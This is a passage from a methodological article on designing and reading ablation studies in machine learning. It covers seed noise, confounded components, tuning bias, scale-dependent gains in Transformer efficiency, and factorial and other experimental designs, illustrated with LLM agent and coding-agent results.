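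Run-to-run noise can be much larger when fine-tuning on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of 18.22 (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) over five seeds on one language task. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper on adapting vision models with few examples, the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28% of the score. Every number in its ablation tables comes from a single run. At that noise level, removing a component would have to lower the score by about 80% on a typical dataset for the difference to reach two standard errors.

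Several papers have retested their own ablations, with mixed results:

- *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) removed different sets of shortcut connections from a small language model and trained each version with the same five seeds. The worst run of one version had a loss of 6.508 and the best run of the other 7.568, so the difference is beyond doubt.
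- *Gaze World Model* (2026) retrained two versions with three seeds each. Removing one part of the training objective cost 1.9 points on one measure (p = 0.04), but the loss of 1.1 points on another could be chance (p = 0.17).
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training stage on a model with 3 billion parameters. Over three paired seeds, its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the effect on every category of downstream task kept its sign.
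- In *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026), one seed suggested that removing a component improved the model. After averaging over seeds, the authors could detect no effect from any of the three components they had ablated. They had few seeds and only four tasks, so small effects may still exist.

In a single run, one task can account for much of one agent's lead over another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one of them. It recommends measuring the spread between runs before treating a lead of 2 or 3 percentage points as an improvement. Noise can also change an agent's conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse the same simulated financial data three times. When the data contained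 no pattern, all three runs reached the same conclusion in only 70% to 85% of the samples for three leading models.

### How many papers repeat their runs

Some published scores come with no measure of noise. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers about learning on networks of connected items, and had to allow for results without a standard deviation. When the number of runs was unavailable, Ritzert assumed four. The extraction skipped ablation tables, where single runs may well be more common.

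Statistical comparisons are rare in work on language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that two of the twelve papers fully disclosed how the models were run, including the seed and how repeated runs were combined. That was a pilot study with one scorer.

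The usual excuse for not repeating runs is cost, which is reasonable for large training runs. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs and describes this as common practice, because repeated training is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from one training run by measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of the model. Cost is a much weaker excuse for a scaffold like Liu's, where a new run requires no training.

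## Check what was held fixed: removal, tuning, task and scale

Running more seeds makes a row of an ablation table more precise, but it can't separate the effects of two changes made at once. It also can't show whether the result would hold with different settings, on another task or in a larger model, because every run used the same settings, task and model size.

### Does the row change only what it names?

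Tool use in Liu's agent was bundled with the command for submitting an answer, so removing one also removes the other. Moving that command into the part of the prompt that all versions share fixes this. Researchers can check any component the same way, by listing everything that disappears with it (instructions, computing time, parameters, training data) and keeping whatever the ablation's label doesn't name in both versions.

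Prompt length is harder to share. Each of the five blocks makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt might distract a small model whatever it contains. Researchers can control for this by replacing a block with meaningless text of the same length. Liu ran such a control with three seeds per condition and reports these F1 scores:

| Amount of text | Real components | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.198 | 0.031 |
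| Four components | 0.177 | 0.024 |

Liu concludes that agents get worse as components are added because of the components' content, not their length, but the control doesn't quite show that. The padded agents score about as badly as agents without tool use, which suggests that the padding replaced the tool-use block along with the other components. If so, the comparison shows only that real instructions work better than filler. A test of whether length explains the harm from reflection would keep the tool-use block in both versions and compare the reflection block with 258 characters of padding.

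Extra computation is a common confound too. When K agents discuss a question for T rounds, the system makes roughly K × T calls to the language model, while a single agent makes one. Removing the other agents therefore removes both the discussion and most of the computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving every system the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two benchmarks, and the best multi-agent design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the debate won by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget is too small for either system to reason usefully.

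Systems given the same computation budget don't necessarily use the same amount. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini 2.5 agent stopped its visible reasoning well short of the limit, while multi-agent versions produced more of it because they made several calls. An author who claims to have matched computation should report how much each version used.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline could make several attempts. One of the audited studies covers 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and its average accuracies separate the two effects neatly:

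- One attempt by one agent: 0.670
- Debate among five agents: 0.715
- Majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating: 0.747

Accuracy was 0.045 higher with the debate than with a single attempt. The five independent attempts raised accuracy by more than that, and the discussion then lowered it by about 0.03.

Researchers can rarely match tokens, money, time and number of attempts all at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that requires only an inequality. The version used for comparison should use at least as much of the resource in question as the system if the aim is to show that a component helps, and no more than the system if the aim is to show that it doesn't. The majority vote uses less computation than the debate and still wins, so it is fair to conclude that discussion doesn't help on those benchmarks. If the vote had lost, the result would have been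 ambiguous.

### Settings tuned for the full system

Authors usually tune the full system for weeks, then delete a component and rerun everything with the same settings. This looks fair because nothing else changes, but it favours the full system. Let f(version, settings) be the score, and let s and r be the best settings for the full and reduced versions. The row in the table is then

f(full, s) − f(reduced, s) = [f(full, s) − f(reduced, r)] + [f(reduced, r) − f(reduced, s)].

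The bracket after the equals sign compares the two versions, each with its own best settings. The other bracket is the performance the reduced version loses by running with settings chosen for the full version. That loss can't be negative, so the row overstates the component's contribution unless the same settings are best for both versions.

For instance, suppose the document assistant's engineers let search return 20 passages because the check catches the errors that irrelevant passages cause. Without the check, the assistant scores 64, but reducing the passages to 8 might raise that to 67. The check would then be worth 3 points rather than the 6 in the table. The 6-point drop measures the effect of the check failing in the running system, and the 3-point drop measures the effect of designing the assistant without it.

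Research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, shows how large the effect of tuning can be. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten others on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported that several of the newer optimisers trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many of those papers had used as their baseline. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

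Using the same settings for every optimiser wouldn't have solved the problem, because the best weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Moving one setting away from its best value could easily change the ranking of the leading optimisers. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. This is itself an OAT search, repeated from new starting points, so it can still miss interactions between settings.

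Ablations of training data have the same weakness. AI companies often train small models on several candidate datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate, on both validation loss and downstream benchmarks.

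A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η (g · v) + ½ η² (gᵀHg),

where g is the gradient on the training data, v is the gradient on the validation data and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. At a tiny learning rate, the first term decides which dataset is better. At a higher rate, the curvature term matters too, and it may favour the other dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing datasets at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a tuned model with a billion parameters to above 0.95. Their evidence concerns datasets, so the shortcut may not work for ablating parts of a network.

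Retuning every setting for every row often takes too much compute, but retuning the learning rate is a reasonable minimum when a row involves training. Tuning should use different data from the final test. Krishnamachari warns that if researchers tuned every parameter on the workload behind their headline numbers, those numbers measure tuning rather than generalisation.

### A different task or model

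Liu also ran the agent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. The best agent on HotpotQA had only tool use, but the best on GSM8K also had structured reasoning and reflection. It answered 43% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 22% for tool use alone and 24% for all five components. In the published scores, adding only reflection to tool use raises the GSM8K score from 22% to 33%, although Liu writes that adding any single component lowers it.

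These are single-seed results on 100 questions, and the 95% interval for the best agent runs from 33% to 53%. The tool-use component also differs between the two benchmarks, so the task isn't the only thing that changed. Still, an engineer who saw only the HotpotQA table would have no reason to try the agent that did best on GSM8K.

Model size made at least as much difference. The next table compares the original 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one on HotpotQA, using differences calculated from Liu's single-seed scores.

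| Component | Added to tool use, 8B | Added to tool use, 70B | Removed from full agent, 8B | Removed from full agent, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.072 | +0.072 | 0.000 | −0.057 |
| Memory | −0.104 | +0.043 | −0.044 | −0.062 |
| Planning | −0.080 | +0.030 | −0.003 | −0.033 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | +0.022 | +0.068 | −0.011 |

With the larger model, each of the four components helps when added alone to tool use but hurts in the full agent. Engineers relying on the smaller model's table would have rejected reflection, the best single addition for the larger model.

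The contrast between the two models is probably overstated. Over ten seeds, the smaller model's effects shrank to −0.040 for reflection and close to zero for the others. The larger model has only one seed, and its score with tool use alone, 0.369, is the second lowest of its 16 agents with tools. If that score was low by chance, every addition would look better than it is. If the larger model's scores are as noisy as the smaller one's, the change in reflection's effect from −0.040 to +0.072 is about two standard errors. Liu also compressed the larger model to 4-bit precision.

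Results from other models don't settle whether size is the cause. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.007 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.004 for one with 7 billion. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components of the scaffold.

Similar changes occur in larger agents. *VeriTrace* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes research reports, repeats two ablations with a second language model. On the queries most likely to trigger the mechanisms under study, one removal lowered the report score by 4.61 points with the original model but by only 1.43 with the second. The other removal lowered it by 2.98 points with the original model and 1.36 with the second. The difference between the two removals therefore shrank from 1.63 points to 0.07, although the second model's baseline comes from a single run.

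An ablation table holds even the wording of a component fixed. Liu rewrote the prompt blocks in three equivalent ways and tested six agents with each. Tool use alone beat the full agent every time, by 3% to 20%, but the agents' rankings agreed only weakly across wordings, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. A claim about "reflection" in general therefore needs more support than a test of one 258-character paragraph.

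### Small-scale ablations and a 22,000-fold gain

The most thorough test of whether ablation results carry over to larger scales looked at language model training as a whole. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, looks for the sources of that gain.

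Compute-equivalent gain measures progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Suppose the old method reaches a certain loss using C arithmetic operations (FLOPs). If the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), its compute-equivalent gain is f(C). A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. The gain can vary with C, so a table with one number per innovation is accurate at every scale only if f is constant.

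Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach. They tried at least three learning rates for each version.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
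| Train with AdamW instead of SGD, an older optimiser | 1.67 |
| Encode word positions as rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Use the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Use a simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| Change how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, multiplying them would give the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older network design that did well in the tuning study by Melis and colleagues. The product for that comparison was 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9.

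Moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the predicted and the measured total (21.7/3.55 and 7.9/1.33), so nearly all the shortfall comes from the four newer components. That breakdown depends on how the gains are measured. The measured gains above come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the newer components, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM. The combined gain is smaller than the product under both methods.

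The design suggests that the innovations depend on one another rather than overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the separate gains by removing parts of a modern model, and leave-one-out effects add up to more than the combined gain when components depend on one another. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If they had added the newer components one at a time to the Retro Transformer, the separate gains would probably have been smaller.

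The tested innovations give a combined gain of 7.9, far below the estimated total of 22,000. Other papers estimate further gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. Because the gains multiply, logarithms give a fairer comparison. On a log scale, the tested innovations explain about 21% of the estimated progress, and the estimates from other papers bring the total to 43%.

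### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely source for much of the rest by training the same designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger exponent α means that additional compute lowers the loss faster.

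| Design | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

Because the exponents differ, the efficiency gap depends on the target loss. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of it. Solving the formula for compute gives C = (A/ℓ)^(1/α), where ℓ is the remaining distance from the minimum, so the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute is proportional to ℓ raised to the power −(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about −4.2. Reducing ℓ from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, close to the reported change from 7.9 to 29. At the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, the LSTM needs an estimated 77 times as much.

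The small-scale result was therefore accurate for its loss target, but it would have badly understated the Transformer's value for larger models. Running more seeds at the same size would not have revealed this.

The modern and Retro Transformers have similar exponents, differing by 0.004, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. But by the fitted exponents, the gain from the newer components would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10¹⁶ FLOPs and the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs they use for 2023.

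At that 2023 level, their extrapolation gives a total gain of about 3,360:

- Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute better between model size and training data contributes 3.7.
- The other innovations contribute 2.6, most of it the literature estimate for mixture-of-experts models.

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000.

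This extrapolation extends roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve anchored to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Without that anchor, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this variant also changes the predictions for models they trained. The anchored range is fairer, but it is so wide that rough agreement with 22,000 is weak support. The 22,000 figure is also uncertain, since the paper cites an argument that correcting for selection bias might lower it about tenfold. The growing gap within the experiments is much better evidence than any total for 2023.

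### Could tuning explain the trend?

If the larger LSTMs had worse settings than the smaller ones, the LSTMs' exponent would look too low. To avoid this, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They tested eight rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5% of the recommended amount of data per trial, and fitted a curve that gives the best rate for any size. They also checked dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Published advice was to use it in LSTMs, but at one size the recommended dropout raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5, so following the advice would have weakened the baseline.

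They didn't retune every setting at every size, and they concede that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gap or change the trend. A small tuning error can't account for a 29-fold difference. With an exponent of 0.067, a 2% error in the LSTM's distance from the minimum loss would change its estimated compute by about 30%. But an error that grew with model size would change the exponent, on which the extrapolation depends heavily.

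Studies of optimisers have produced a dispute of this kind. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from the newer optimisers Muon and Soap fell from about 1.4 for the smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a steady speedup of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model, using rules derived for each optimiser. With the wrong rules, the speedup vanished as the models grew.

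Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for model size, by extrapolating from smaller models. A full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters showed that its extrapolated settings were close to optimal, but this doesn't show that Muon's were equally good. The two studies differ in other ways, so tuning may not be the whole explanation, but a component that seems to lose its value with scale may only need different settings.

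### The baseline also determines the rate of progress

When a gain depends on scale, the choice of baseline affects how fast the gain appears to grow as well as its size. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but with no new algorithm. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

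The constant factor of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. If the advantage does grow with compute, the MIT estimate understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

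A component that helps at small scale can also hurt at large scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A small-scale ablation would correctly show that the filter helps the small model, but a team that therefore kept the filter for the large model would make that model worse.

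## Choose a design that fits the budget

Testing for interactions, noise, tuning and scale takes extra runs, and few teams have the budget for all of them. The table below lists the main designs and the number of runs each needs for five and for ten on/off components. One run means testing one version of the system with one seed, so three seeds triple every figure.

| Design | Runs for k components | k = 5 | k = 10 | What it measures |
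|---|---|---|---|---|
| One OAT table | k + 1 | 6 | 11 | Effects at one baseline |
| Add-one-in and leave-one-out tables | 2k + 2 | 12 | 22 | Effects at both extremes |
| Ablation path | k(k + 1)/2 + 1 | 16 | 56 | Which few changes bring most of the gain |
| Fractional factorial, at least resolution IV | 2^(k − p) | 16 | 32 | Main effects |
| Fractional factorial, resolution V | 2^(k − p) | 16 | 128 | Main effects and two-way interactions |
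| Full factorial | 2^k | 32 | 1,024 | Every main effect and interaction |
| Shapley values from m random orders | m(k − 1) + 2 | 42 | 92 | Average credit over orders |
| OAT from r random baselines (Morris) | r(k + 1) | 60 | 110 | Average effects and how much they vary |
| Sobol' indices | N(k + 2) | 7,000 | 12,000 | Shares of the variance |

The figures assume ten random orders, ten random baselines and N = 1,000. The experimenter halves the full factorial p times, and the resolution describes which effects they can distinguish with the remaining runs.

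With five components, the last three designs take more runs than testing every version. The full factorial is usually the best choice for a team with a small scaffold and runs that take little compute, but it soon becomes impossible as components are added. In *ABLATOR*, Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023) evaluated 2,337 models to study 21 design choices in a Transformer for tabular data. Even if each choice had only two settings, there would be about 2.1 million combinations.

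### Why a factorial experiment gets more from each run

An OAT table is an inefficient way to measure main effects, although it seems to save runs. To see why, let σ be the standard deviation of one version's score across runs.

1. In a full factorial with N = 2^k runs, each component is on in half the runs and off in the other half. Its main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 scores, so the variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.
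2. In an OAT table with m runs per version, each effect has a variance of 2σ²/m, as before.
3. The two variances are equal when m = N/2.
4. The OAT table has k + 1 versions, so it then takes (k + 1)N/2 runs, which is (k + 1)/2 times as many as the factorial.

In a three-component example from Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, the OAT experimenter has to run each of four versions four times to match a factorial with 8 runs. That makes 16 runs, or twice as many. OAT needs 96 runs to match a factorial with 32 for five components, and 5,632 to match one with 1,024 for ten.

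A factorial has this advantage because it uses every run to estimate every component's effect, while each row of an OAT table compares only two versions. A balanced fraction of the factorial has the same advantage. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, give the example of a fraction that tests seven factors in eight runs. An OAT plan also takes eight runs, but its estimates have four times the variance.

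In Chong's experiment on document question answering, each version's score has a standard error of about 0.1. Each row of the leave-one-out table compares two scores, so its standard error is about 0.14. A main effect uses all 16 versions and has a standard error of about 0.05. The completeness check's effect is 0.24 ± 0.14 in the leave-one-out table, which could be zero, while its main effect of 0.39 ± 0.05 is clearly above zero.

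Authors who still want an OAT table can make it somewhat more precise by running the baseline more often than the other versions, since every row uses it. With k components, the best allocation runs the baseline √k times as often as each other version. The number of runs needed to match a factorial design's precision then falls from 3 to 2.6 times the factorial's for five components, and from 5.5 to 4.3 times for ten.

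The ratio (k + 1)/2 applies only to main effects. If components interact, the OAT table measures each component's effect at the baseline instead of its main effect, and more runs will not remove the difference. Sometimes a team needs the effect at the baseline, for instance when it is deciding whether to delete one component from a finished system.

The main reason to pay for a full factorial is the choice it gives afterwards. As Box (1961) points out, it provides independent estimates of every main effect and interaction. It also contains every version that a team might want to deploy. Chong recorded how long each version took to answer, and found six for which no other version was both better and faster:

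| Version | Quality (1–5) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Bare system | 3.60 | 78 |
| Section expansion and contents-guided retrieval | 3.90 | 80 |
| Agentic search and contents-guided retrieval | 4.09 | 95 |
| All except the completeness check | 4.11 | 103 |
| Completeness check only | 4.31 | 169 |
| Full system | 4.35 | 175 |

A leave-one-out table would contain only two of these six, the full system and the one without the completeness check. Small timing differences mean little. Contents-guided retrieval took 107 seconds alone and 80 with section expansion, though it's hard to see how an extra retrieval step could save 27 seconds.

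### Eight of sixteen combinations

A fractional factorial saves runs by giving up the ability to distinguish certain effects. Statisticians call two effects aliased when the chosen runs can't separate them. Ho and colleagues used such a design for the adapter that helps coding agents write input files for scientific simulators. It has four components:

- Retrieval (R) searches the simulator's documentation and examples by meaning.
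- The compulsory check (S) stops the agent from finishing until its files pass validation, up to a limited number of retries.
- The optional check (X) lets the agent run the same validation while drafting.
- Memory (M) adds a short crib sheet of simulator vocabulary to the prompt.

A full factorial would take 16 versions. One way to choose eight is to take every setting of the first three components and switch memory on whenever an odd number of those three are on, so that every version has an even number of components on. The table gives the average scores from three runs on 17 tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The score measures how closely the agent's files match a reference, from 0 to 1.

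| Components on | Score | R and S | X and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | same | same |
| R, M | 0.885 | different | different |
| S, M | 0.919 | different | different |
| R, S | 0.857 | same | same |
| X, M | 0.921 | same | same |
| R, X | 0.893 | different | different |
| S, X | 0.917 | different | different |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 | same | same |

The last two columns show whether the two components in a pair have the same setting (both on or both off), and the columns are identical. An interaction between retrieval and the compulsory check, or between the optional check and memory, would therefore appear as a difference between the "same" rows and the "different" rows. The "same" rows average 0.893 and the "different" rows 0.904, which corresponds to an interaction of about −0.02, but the eight scores aren't enough to determine which pair produced it. Both pairs might contribute,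 or two larger interactions might partly cancel.

The other interactions are aliased in the same way. The interaction between retrieval and the optional check shares an estimate of +0.014 with the interaction between the compulsory check and memory. The remaining two interactions share an estimate of +0.004. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, so none can be distinguished from noise.

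Main effects do better, because two-way interactions cancel out of them. Among the four versions with retrieval, the two checks have the same setting in two and different settings in two, and the same is true among the four versions without it. Any interaction between the checks therefore adds equally to both averages. Ho and colleagues report these main effects:

| Component | Main effect on GEOS |
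|---|---|
| Optional check | +0.011 |
| Memory | +0.008 |
| Compulsory check | −0.008 |
| Retrieval | −0.037 |

The standard error, calculated from the spread of the three runs, is about 0.009. Only retrieval has a clear effect, and it makes the agent worse.

Even this result is aliased with the three-way interaction of the other components, because the versions with retrieval have one or three of those components on, while the versions without it have none or two. In most systems, a three-way interaction is less likely than a main effect. Ho and colleagues also added a ninth version with everything except retrieval, which allows a direct check. It scored 0.911, compared with 0.885 for the full adapter, and this difference agrees with the main effect in direction and roughly in size.

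They describe this ninth version as the combination that the main effects predict to be best, but the published effect of its compulsory check is negative. The published effects instead predict that the optional check with memory is best. That combination was already among the eight versions and had the highest score. The ninth version is still a useful test of the additive formula, which predicts a score of 0.923 for it. Its actual score is about one standard error lower.

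The same four components had very different effects on two other simulators. On OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow, the compulsory check raised the score by 0.168, and no other component changed it by more than 0.007. On LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, memory raised the score by 2.13 points out of 10 and retrieval raised it by 1.55 with one language model. With another model, no effect exceeded 0.52. Both experiments used one run per version, and the LAMMPS experiment had only nine tasks.

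Ho and colleagues write that the compulsory check was the dominant component on both GEOS and OpenFOAM, but the GEOS factorial doesn't support this claim for GEOS. They base their case for the adapter mainly on ten harder GEOS tasks. The bare agent scored 0.720 on these tasks, partly because it sometimes returned unusable files that scored zero. Versions with at least two components scored between 0.768 and 0.783. However, Ho and colleagues tested only four of the 16 combinations on these tasks, too few to estimate main effects. Adding the compulsory check to the optional check and memory raised the score by 0.015, about one standard error.

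If an aliased interaction matters to a decision, running the other eight versions completes the full factorial and separates every aliased pair. If the budget doesn't allow that, the main effects offer a hint about which interaction is more likely, since components with large effects interact more often. Here that would favour an interaction that includes retrieval. Rocke (2025) teaches this standard half-fraction design in *Fractional Factorial Designs* with an experiment on the stability of a chemical product, where the four factors are temperature and the concentrations of acid, catalyst and monomer.

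### A half-fraction of Liu's agent

The eight-run design has resolution IV, so main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. At resolution V, main effects and two-way interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more components.

With five components, half of the 32 versions are enough for resolution V. Their 16 scores are just enough to estimate the overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. Liu published all 32 scores, so we can calculate these estimates from only the 16 versions with an even number of components and compare them with the estimates from all 32.

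| Component | Even half (16 runs) | Odd half (16 runs) | All 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.165 | +0.158 | +0.162 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.020 | +0.003 | +0.012 |
| Reflection | +0.009 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| Memory | −0.022 | −0.016 | −0.019 |
| Planning | −0.016 | −0.051 | −0.033 |

In either half, every component's main effect has the same sign as in the full experiment. An engineer who kept the components with positive main effects would therefore choose tool use, structured reasoning and reflection whether they ran one half or the full experiment. The agent with just those three components scored 0.271, the second highest of the 32.

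The two estimates for planning differ most, at −0.016 in one half and −0.051 in the other. Aliasing could explain the difference, because each half mixes planning's main effect with the four-way interaction of the other components, but noise could also explain it. If every agent's score is as noisy as those of the agents with tool use, a main effect from 16 runs has a standard error of 0.019, and the gap between the two estimates is only 1.3 times the standard error of their difference.

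The interaction estimates are less dependable. The interaction between planning and memory is −0.031 in the even half but +0.018 across all 32 runs. In the even half, it is aliased with the three-way interaction of tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu singles out that combination because its three-way interaction is +0.175 with planning and memory off, the largest in the data. The 95% interval runs from +0.004 to +0.352, so the true value may be much smaller. If this three-way interaction is real, a half-fraction would wrongly attribute part of it to planning and memory.

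A half-fraction is therefore a good choice for main effects and a reasonable first look at two-way interactions. For this agent, it takes 10 more runs than an OAT table and cuts the standard error of each component's effect from 0.054 to 0.019.

### Several baselines instead of one

A factorial design requires planning every combination in advance. Modellers who prefer to change one component at a time can get part of the benefit by repeating the analysis from several random baselines, as in the method of Morris. Each baseline gives one effect per component. The average of these effects measures how much the component matters, and their standard deviation measures how much its effect depends on the other components. It is best to average the absolute values too, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary average.

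Morris's original version makes each change on top of the previous one, as in a cumulative table, while the radial version returns to the baseline after each change, as in a leave-one-out table. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) compares the two and finds the radial version better. It describes an ordinary OAT analysis as a radial design of size one, so a modeller who has already run an OAT analysis can extend it by adding baselines.

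Machine-learning researchers need to interpret the standard deviation carefully, because it can reflect noise as well as interactions. Morris designed the method for computer models that give the same output every time, where any variation in an on/off component's effect comes from interactions. In Liu's single-seed data, tool use has an average effect of +0.162 over all 16 settings of the other components, with a standard deviation of 0.040. Reflection has an average effect of +0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.042. Neither standard deviation is evidence of an interaction, because noise alone gives the difference between two single-seed scores a standard deviation of about 0.054.

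To estimate Shapley values by sampling, the experimenter similarly builds cumulative tables for m random orders, rather than every possible order, and averages each component's credit. All the tables share the bare and full systems, so this requires evaluating m(k − 1) + 2 systems. The average is exact only when it includes every order. For reflection in Liu's agent, the credit has a standard deviation of 0.036 across orders. Its Shapley value is +0.004, and an estimate from ten random orders would have a standard error of 0.011, before counting run-to-run noise. Ten orders are enough to identify the components that matter a lot, but not to rank the rest.

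Sobol' indices are the shares of variance introduced earlier. For memory in the document assistant without its check, the first-order index is about 6%. The total index, which also includes every interaction involving memory, is about 10%. To estimate both indices for k factors, a modeller draws two random samples of N settings each. For each factor, the modeller then copies the first sample but replaces that factor's values with those from the second. This gives k + 2 samples, which take N(k + 2) runs, often thousands.

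This method makes little sense for on/off components until k is well above ten, because a full factorial design gives the indices exactly. It suits numerical settings, such as the learning rate, in a model that takes a fraction of a second to run. The 2011 paper notes that a modeller can use a radial design with a few baselines to find the factors that matter, then add more baselines if precise indices seem worth the extra runs.

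### Improving a system one change at a time

Most objections to OAT assume that the experimenter wants to explain a system. Engineers often just want a better one, and for that purpose OAT has a respectable defence. Frey and colleagues studied an adaptive version with simple rules:

1. Test a starting configuration.
2. Change one factor and test again.
3. Keep the change if the result is the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
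4. Go on to the next factor, until each has had a turn.

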